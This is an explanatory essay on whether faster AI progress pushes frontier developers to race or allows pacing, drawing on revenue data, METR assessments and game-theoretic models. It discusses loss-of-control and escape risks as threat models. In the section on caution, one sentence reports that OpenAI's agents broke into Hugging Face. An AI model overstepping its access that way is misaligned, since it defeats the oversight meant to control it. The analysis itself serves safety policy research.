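# How faster AI progress affects racing, caution and security among AI developers

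## What faster progress means, and what caution requires

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models near the most capable in existence. In September 2026, Martin named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Others, including the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. Each company decides how long to test a new model, how well to guard it and when to release it, taking the others into account. The same month, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own.

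### What the developers compete for

Revenue pays for the computing power that trains the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

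Investors also add pressure. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin argues that the likely market reaction discourages slowing down even when executives sincerely want to. Staff can also leave. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers, was leaving after 27 years to found a company with a colleague. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), some sources attributed burnout at Google to feeling one step behind competitors, while others blamed a military contract.

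Influence matters most to companies that say they entered the race to change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's aim as showing that careful development can succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. That plan presumably works only if Anthropic stays near the front. The largest prize is a decisive capability, one so powerful that whoever has it first could keep the others from catching up. Governments think in these terms as well. Curi and colleagues quote the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

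The leading AI developers are also closely matched. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models shrank during 2025 and that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. When rivals are this close, a short delay can change who leads.

### What caution consists of

Caution means work that delays or limits a model for the sake of safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists most of these measures as rules he wants governments to impose. Outside testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They would also hire people to attack their systems,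 report serious incidents promptly, and hold back or withdraw a model that failed testing. Caution also includes alignment research, the attempt to make models reliably do what people intend.

Few developers publish how long their precautions take. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it into more secure systems. It released Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after finding that evidence.

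Outside checks have taken longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, for a single study of how fast the company was progressing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

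Alignment research has no natural end, but Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on it before models reach critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The time needed for caution therefore ranges from two weeks to a couple of years, depending on the precaution.

### Pace, leads and acceleration

Pace is how much capability developers gain per calendar month. A convenient scale for capability is the Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

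A lead can be measured in two ways, and much confusion comes from mixing them. The capability lead is how much better the leader's best model is than the rival's at the same moment. The calendar lead is how many months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Take July 16, 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a score of 157.3. The best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.5, a capability lead of about five points. At 14 points a year, Moonshot would need a little over four months to make that up. The record agrees: the first model to beat Kimi K3's score, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out nineteen weeks earlier. (The error ranges of the two scores just overlap, and models that companies keep to themselves do not appear in the index, so this is a rough figure.)

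When both sides improve at the same steady rate, the two leads are tied together:

capability lead = pace × calendar lead

If the pace of AI progress doubles and the calendar lead stays at about four months, the gap grows from five points to ten. If the gap stays at five points instead, it equals a lead of only about two months.

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Pacing means deliberately holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Amodei, who popularized the term, stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Martin describes the hope as slowing development just enough to get the safeguards right in time.

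"Faster progress" can mean early arrival, a fast rate, or acceleration. Early arrival means that a given level of ability appears sooner than people expected, whatever happens afterwards. A fast rate means that every month brings a large gain, and acceleration means that the monthly gain itself keeps growing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, brought the first two at once. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning training matched it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Scores also rose faster among reasoning models, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for other models.

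Early arrival of advanced AI reduces preparation time once, while a fast rate of progress means developers give up more for every month they spend testing. If progress is accelerating, a developer's estimate of what it gives up by testing for a month will be out of date by the time the testing ends.

Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds more hours than the last, but the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers usually use the logarithmic scale and call this growth steady.

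### Has progress sped up?

Probably yes, for tasks whose answers a computer can check. How much depends on whose models one counts.

Amodei made the strongest statement in September 2026, when he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, models help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

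The one clear change of pace in public models came earlier, with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis does not settle whether the pace stepped up once or keeps rising. The fourth measure, a set of coding puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

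The index scores up to June 2026 look more like a single step. The top score rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both rates are just under 15 points a year. By the beginning of August, no newer public model had passed Fable 5. The public scores to that point do not support Amodei's claim, but they do not refute it either, because he could see unreleased models.

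Time horizons show a similar trend with larger numbers. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about three and a half months for more recent models alone, which raises annual growth from a bit more than threefold to roughly tenfold. The estimates for the best models are imprecise, however. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

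The best evidence for a second, more recent speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the eleven weeks already mentioned, when METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Its figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too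 low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

METR partly supports Amodei's view of the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its findings fit Amodei's timing less well, because its comparison begins in October 2025 and cannot single out the summer. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

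Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document stated this less confidently. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The published evidence on OpenAI concerns effort more than results. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

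Google DeepMind started further behind. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model entered a widely used ranking in ninth place in October 2026 (FutureSearch, 2026). In July, a DeepMind employee had told Axios that the company did not prioritise coding agents while it was defending its search business.

Even so, in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The remark does not establish that DeepMind's progress has sped up, because AI could supply a large share of the gains while other sources of progress shrink, leaving the total rate unchanged. More frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster improvement, which is why Epoch AI adjusted for release frequency in its analysis.

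Almost all of the measured speed-up is in coding, mathematics and similar work, where automatic checking makes training easy. Models have improved more slowly at work that requires judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Designing such tests is a large part of caution, so a developer whose coding has doubled in speed may still be evaluating its models at the old rate.

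It is unclear whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, but a rate that has doubled relative to an earlier average is as consistent with a one-time increase as with continuing acceleration.

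### Why speed might undermine caution

Faster progress does not necessarily lead to more racing. Within a day of Amodei's essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with his call to slow down. The claim that faster progress still makes caution harder has four parts.

If one reckless company skips its tests, the others must either do the same or watch it pull ahead, and the faster AI progresses, the further behind each month of testing leaves them. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

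Suspicion can also push developers to race, even when none of them is reckless. Much of the newest progress happens inside companies, months before outsiders can examine it, and a developer that cannot see what its rivals have may assume the worst. Companies also have a competitive motive for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

Theft of model weights threatens the lead a careful developer hopes to use for safety work, because the thief immediately gets what took the developer months to build. If new models arrive faster than the developer can secure them, more models are open to theft and the developer has less time to protect each one.

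The fourth part is that an alarming advance or accident at one company can unsettle its competitors, its investors and then governments, and each may react to the others before anyone knows what happened. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying China would not join it.

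## What a delay costs when progress is fast

A developer that stops for a month while its rivals continue loses one month of its calendar lead. If it was three months ahead, it loses a third of that lead, whether the industry is moving slowly or quickly.

Faster progress does increase the capability that a developer lacks during a delay. On Epoch AI's index, a month's delay means going without a little over one point at the pace of reasoning models, and half a point at the pace of other models. New models also need testing more often. If proper checks take the same time per model at any pace, faster progress means more delays, and repeated delays are mostly what uses up a lead.

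### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not a forecast. Suppose capability advances in steps, each large enough that the new model needs its own safety checks, which take three months. The leading developer is three months ahead of a rival that skips the checks. The leader works on its next model while checking the current one, but completes the next step only after those checks are finished.

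With a step every four months, the leader finishes its checks before the next model is ready, so they don't slow it down. With a step every two months, the leader needs three months per step and the rival needs two, so the leader loses a month per step. The rival catches up after nine months, at the end of the leader's third step. With a step every month, the leader loses two months per step, and the rival catches up after four and a half months, halfway through the leader's second step.

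For a lead of L months, checks of C months and a step every P months, where C is longer than P:

time until the lead is gone = L × C / (C − P)

As the steps get very short, this time shrinks towards L, so a three-month lead always lasts at least three months. But the leader gets less safety work out of the lead, with three checked steps at the two-month pace, one and a half at the one-month pace, and barely more than one at any much faster pace.

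All this assumes that the lead stays at three months when the pace changes. It may instead stay the same in capability, for instance because the leader has one good idea that its rival lacks. A lead of one and a half steps lasts three months when each step takes two months. If the pace doubles, the same lead lasts only six weeks. A one-month pause then uses up two thirds of it, and with three-month checks the rival catches up before the leader has finished checking a single model.

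| Time per step | Checks due per year at full pace | Capability forgone in a one-month pause | Three-month lead gone after | One-and-a-half-step lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | a quarter of a step | never | never |
| 2 months | 6 | half a step | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 12 | one step | 4½ months | 2¼ months |

It is hard to say which version is closer to reality. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Leads have therefore become shorter in calendar time while progress has sped up, which fits the second version better. But competition also became much fiercer, which may explain much of the change.

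The result changes again if a better model helps its owner build the next one faster. Suppose each step takes half as long as the one before (four months, then two, then one), and the rival follows the same path three months behind. Without checks, the leader completes its steps in months 4, 6 and 7, and the rival in months 7, 9 and 10. The calendar lead stays at three months, but the capability lead grows from less than one step to two steps by month 7.

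With the three-month checks added, the leader completes its steps in months 4, 7 and 10. By month 10 the rival has drawn level, and its next step takes two weeks, while the leader's still takes three months. The safety checks add no time to the leader's first step, one month to the second and two months to the third, so a developer that judged by its first step would have thought they caused no delay.

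That calculation favors the leader by assuming it can use each new model in its own research while the checks are still running. If the leader has to wait for the results, it falls behind sooner. If the checks delay only the release to customers and research continues regardless, the leader loses some sales but keeps its whole lead. In that case, however, unchecked models will have helped to build their successors by the time the checks are finished.

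### The safety range

Speed can also make a developer less safe when no rival is chasing it. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes on his own account, offered a simple model of this that treats AI capability as a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation shows the developer how close the frontier is to the edge, and what Carlsmith calls capability restraint lets the developer stop before the frontier leaves the range. He admits that the model leaves a lot out, since capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and the risks that different developers create can interact.

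*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this picture to argue that racing undermines safety research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) If racing makes development twice as fast at every moment, researchers have only half as long to use the models at any given level of capability before more capable ones replace them, so expected safety progress is lower at every level. Risk evaluation also loses much of its value, because a developer that cannot stop has little use for a warning.

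The argument is easier to test as a product:

safety progress per step = safety work per month × months per step

Doubling the pace halves the last term. The conclusion follows unless the developer also does more safety work per month. Having more capable models to do this work doesn't make up the difference, because a slower developer eventually gets the same models and can use each of them for longer. To do as much safety work in total, the faster developer would have to do twice as much per month with models of equal ability. That could happen if racing attracted a great deal of money and computing power and safety teams received their share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to shift people and AI models towards capabilities instead, which seems more likely given the commercial pressures on these companies.

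However, halving the time between models does not necessarily halve the safety progress made on each one. In the worked example, a developer that goes from a step every eight months to one every four loses nothing, because its checks take only three. Safety research probably also has diminishing returns, so researchers learn more in their first months with a new model than in their last. The direction of the claim looks right, but the size of the effect depends on how much useful work remained when the next model arrived.

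The claim also compares a developer that races with the same developer going slower, and leaves out other developers. If a careful company slows down and a reckless one passes it, the most capable model then belongs to a company with a narrower safety range. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls using an advantage for safety work "burning a lead", and points out that this gives a developer only as much time as its lead contains. A company that keeps slowing down after that drops out of the race, and the companies still in it remain as dangerous as before.

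Delay does harm even when a developer has no rivals, because it postpones whatever good safe AI would do. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith roughly estimates the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. He assumes that safe superintelligence would end both dangers. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who counts the survival of civilisation, or about 1 percentage point, for someone who counts the lives of people now alive. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk is falling and hardly at all on how high it is, so a delay that doesn't lower the risk is a loss even when the risk is high.

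### The case that speed helps

There is a reasonable case, based on the same arithmetic, that faster progress makes caution easier, because a leader with a given lead in months can pause for longer. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and only needs to stay one full step ahead to keep its customers. If a step takes four months, it is only three quarters of a step ahead and cannot pause. If a step takes two months, it is one and a half steps ahead and can pause for one month. If a step takes one month, it is three steps ahead and can pause for two months.

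This works well for a single long pause over an unusually dangerous model, but less well for recurring checks. If every model needs a three-month check, the leader completes only one checked step before its margin falls to a single step. This is true at both of the faster paces, because the extra room and the extra checks cancel out exactly with these numbers.

A capability lead might also grow large enough to end the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. Dominance might require, say, AI at level 30 when competitors are at level 15. They also argue that leads of that size are hard to build. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up, and followers can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They allow that rapid improvement in algorithms,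 with each model finding better methods for the next, could still produce big leads. The optimistic case, in which a lead ends the contest, therefore depends on the kind of acceleration that makes a mistake by the leader most dangerous.

Fast progress may also discourage rivals who are far behind. A company with almost no chance of winning gains little by cutting corners, and might prefer the winner to be careful. If such companies race less hard, the leader has less reason to fear being overtaken. If powerful AI arrives early, newcomers also have less time to buy chips and build teams, so fewer of them are in contention by then. But a company only a few weeks behind has more reason to hurry when powerful AI is close. Experiments can test whether trailing companies give up or take more risks, and equilibrium models can examine whether a leader would choose to use its lead for safety.

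The argument against delay that safety researchers themselves take most seriously is that slowing frontier AI may also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out fairly before arguing against racing. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Capable models can also do some of the research. If safety progress depends on frontier models in both ways, a delay achieves less than its supporters hope.

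In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable models help build more capable models. In the second, models that people can use safely help make the next ones safe, evaluate risks and coordinate restraint. He wants the second loop to outpace the first or hold it back. The best time for this work is what he calls a sweet spot, when models are good enough to transform safety research but not yet able, given the precautions around them, to disempower humanity. Developers capable of only limited restraint would do better to use it then than earlier.

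So this is an argument for reaching the sweet spot fairly quickly and then staying there as long as possible, but not for going fast throughout. Carlsmith also sees a weakness in any plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment. A developer that has never practised stopping may not manage it when it has to, and earlier restraint could make it easier.

Suppose that, in the worked example, steps shorten from two months to one, and AI labour shortens the checks in proportion, from three months to a month and a half. A three-month lead still lasts nine months, but the leader completes six checked steps in that time instead of three. If AI labour shortened the checks by more than half, the leader would be even better off.

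Some of the checks are not getting much faster at present because AI models are still poor at designing tests, as METR found. Other precautions take as long as people need to carry them out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention legislation, public deliberation and the slow adjustment of institutions. A developer cannot speed these up by running more copies of a model.

Another argument against delay is that some pauses make later progress faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of spending, better hardware and better software. Very rapid progress begins once the total passes a fixed threshold. If developers pause software research but keep buying chips, they reach the threshold with many software improvements still to be found and many AI researchers available to find them. In one run, when developers raised spending three times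 as quickly before the threshold, the peak speed of progress after it roughly doubled. The numbers are illustrative, and the model is as much an argument against racing to spend more as against pausing software research. It suggests that a pause should cover computing power as well as research.

Faster progress increases the competitive disadvantage of caution when every model needs checks that take a fixed time and a rival is close behind or can copy the leader's work. It reduces that disadvantage when the leader's lead in calendar time holds steady, the nearest rival is far behind, and a single long check matters more than a series of them. AI labour can turn the first situation into something like the second, but only if it shortens the checks at least as much as it shortens the development steps.

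### How large the leads are now

The top two developers are almost level, so neither has much of a lead to lose by delaying. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. By October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If Epoch's estimate for the same model can move by two points within weeks, a two-point lead means very little.

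Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11. Two weeks later, Parekh (2026) listed Anthropic and OpenAI as tied at 174 in *AI*, an investor's newsletter.

On those scores, Google's Argon was eight points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, or nearly seven months of progress at the old trend of 14 points a year. Yet Anthropic had been at Argon's level only ten weeks earlier, with Fable 5.1. A short calendar lead had become a large capability lead, much as the optimists describe. The jump from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is also the first sign in the public scores of the recent speed-up that Amodei claimed, although one jump is weak evidence of a new trend.

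Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a different index on December 3. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while Fable 5.2 scored 368. A public closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

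Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for open models in the first part of 2026. Barry puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

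Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A developer deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two times are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed models on the length of the tasks they can do. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they now handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. But open models double it every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would need only about three months to reach the closed models' current level.

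These comparisons cover only public models, and every developer may have something better in private. The relevant lead depends on who pauses. If OpenAI or Anthropic paused alone for two weeks, it would have no measurable lead over the other to absorb the delay. If all the leading closed developers paused together, they would have roughly three months before the best open model caught up, and perhaps six months in hacking. A joint pause as long as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would use up most of the three months. Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment research, which is four to eight times as long as that three-month lead.

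## When self-interested developers would slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can at least show when developers that care only about profit would slow down without an enforceable agreement.

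Its main tool is the equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and a game can have several. Martin compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that both slowed down. In a coordination game, each developer wants to do what the other does, so both racing and both slowing down are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the usual label. Hassabis's answer, taken literally, describes a coordination game, though he gave up nothing by giving it.

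### Two developers and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out which game two profit-seeking developers would be playing. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, which the developers cannot change.

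No disaster can happen while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face a hazard λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, a developer's profit grows at the proportional rate α per unit of its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β per unit of its rival's. If both advance together, both profits therefore grow at the rate α − β per unit of capability. Developers discount future profits at the rate r.

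Suppose the two start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. They can pace, which here means advancing at speed g so that they stay on the threshold, or race at speed 1. Per unit of current profit, each developer's future is worth:

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing makes profits grow faster, while the hazard works like an extra discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and they compare two pairs of them. In the racing pair, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing pair, level developers race up to the threshold and then pace, a developer that is behind races to catch up, and the leader does whatever pays best given that. Their main theorem divides the possible hazards into three ranges:

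- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has both developers pacing forever from a level start on the threshold.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the hazard at which pacing together and racing together are worth the same. Below it, racing together is worth more, and a developer can guarantee itself at least that value by abandoning pacing and racing forever, whatever its rival does. Because it is at the front, it faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much.

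The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing to the threshold. If the hazard is larger than this, the leader slows down even if its rival races no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the leader at the rate β whether or not the leader slows down, so β does not affect the cutoff. The leader can remove the danger alone for a while because the hazard depends only on the more capable developer. A developer that is level or behind cannot remove it by slowing down, since its rival would keep the hazard going.

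Between the cutoffs, the developers are in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader on the threshold and a rival slightly behind. If the leader expects the rival to always race, it races too, because it gets 0.3448 per unit of profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, the same slowdown, with the same technology and profits, leads to permanent safety and both developers gain.

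Developers can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. But as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works only if they prefer pacing together to racing together, so it does not help when the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

Pacing also has to start early. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that developers who are level with each other and already past the threshold will wait only if safety can catch up within about a tenth of a unit of time. That is about a twelfth of the average time until a disaster at that hazard. If safety is further behind, they would lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

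### What happens when the top speed doubles

Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed to 1, so their theorem does not directly show what faster AI progress would do. The following calculation is an extension of their paper. With v as the top speed, the cutoffs become:

lower cutoff = (v − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (v − g)α

This needs no new proof, because measuring time in shorter units makes the top speed 1 again. The game is then the original one with smaller values of g, r and λ.

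The table keeps α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3 and doubles the top speed. It uses two kinds of hazard. One is constant at 0.8 above the threshold, and the other rises linearly from zero at the threshold, with a slope of about 6.4, as in one of the paper's examples.

| | Top speed 1 | Top speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper cutoffs | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 and 3.0 |
| Value if both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
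| Value if both race, constant hazard | 0.357 | 0.556 |
| Equilibria, constant hazard of 0.8 | racing and pacing | racing only |
| Value if both race, rising hazard | 0.345 | 0.318 |
| Equivalent constant hazard | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| Equilibria, rising hazard | racing and pacing | racing and pacing |

If the hazard is constant, doubling the speed of progress eliminates pacing altogether. Danger accumulates with time, while profit grows with capability, so faster progress earns more profit for each month of danger. At the higher speed, both developers earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they would not want even an enforceable agreement to pace. Any objection would have to come from the rest of the world, whose losses the developers do not count. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if developers did count those losses.

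Speeding up safety work in proportion does not restore pacing either, because the cutoffs depend on the absolute difference between the top speed and the speed of safety work, g. If both speeds double, bringing g to 1, the lower cutoff is 1.0, still above the hazard of 0.8. To restore pacing, g would have to rise to 1.2, or 2.4 times its old value.

When the hazard instead rises with distance, faster progress makes it more valuable for developers to solve their coordination problem, but also harder. Racing at double speed takes them into dangerous territory sooner, so joint racing is worth less and pacing together is more attractive. Slowing down alone, however, becomes less attractive. At top speed 1, a leader so far ahead that its rival never catches up would get 0.333 by pacing alone and 0.345 by racing. At top speed 2, it would get 0.25 by pacing alone and 0.318 by racing.

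In Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops. It is as if disaster strikes once the technology crosses an unknown line. Each developer can stop only once, for good. When each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, they stop no later than the point at which the next bit of technology adds more hazard than it adds, proportionally, to profit, with the rival's technology held where it is. Doubling the speed of development doubles both rates, so that point stays where it is and the developers merely reach it sooner. (The paper does not vary the speed, but this follows from its stopping condition.)

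The effect of pace on restraint therefore depends heavily on the source of the danger. Misuse and theft are risks for as long as a dangerous model exists, so they are close to the constant hazard. The risk that a newly trained model escapes control fits the July paper better. If safety research keeps falling further behind, the rising hazard is the better description. All three are probably present, and nobody has measured their proportions.

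The lower cutoff also depends on whether capability enlarges the market or only takes customers from rivals. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, most of a developer's gain would come at its rival's expense. The lower cutoff at top speed 2 would then fall from 1.5 to 0.3, and a constant hazard of 0.8 would again allow pacing. Todd's revenue figures suggest that the market is expanding quickly, which favours racing.

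### Three developers and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models accelerating AI progress during a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Better models speed up research tenfold over the period, and computing power doubles every six months.

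Safety knowledge also accumulates, and a year of it cuts every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a company of some value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

Gan assumes that racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and finds that a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, would stretch it to 69. The 18-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, as do the number of companies, the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and the 40% probability under a strict safety regime. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the prize contest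 to produce that result. The size of the prize and the discount rate of 3% a year are also assumptions, as is the even split of the hazard between time spent at each level of capability and the gains themselves.

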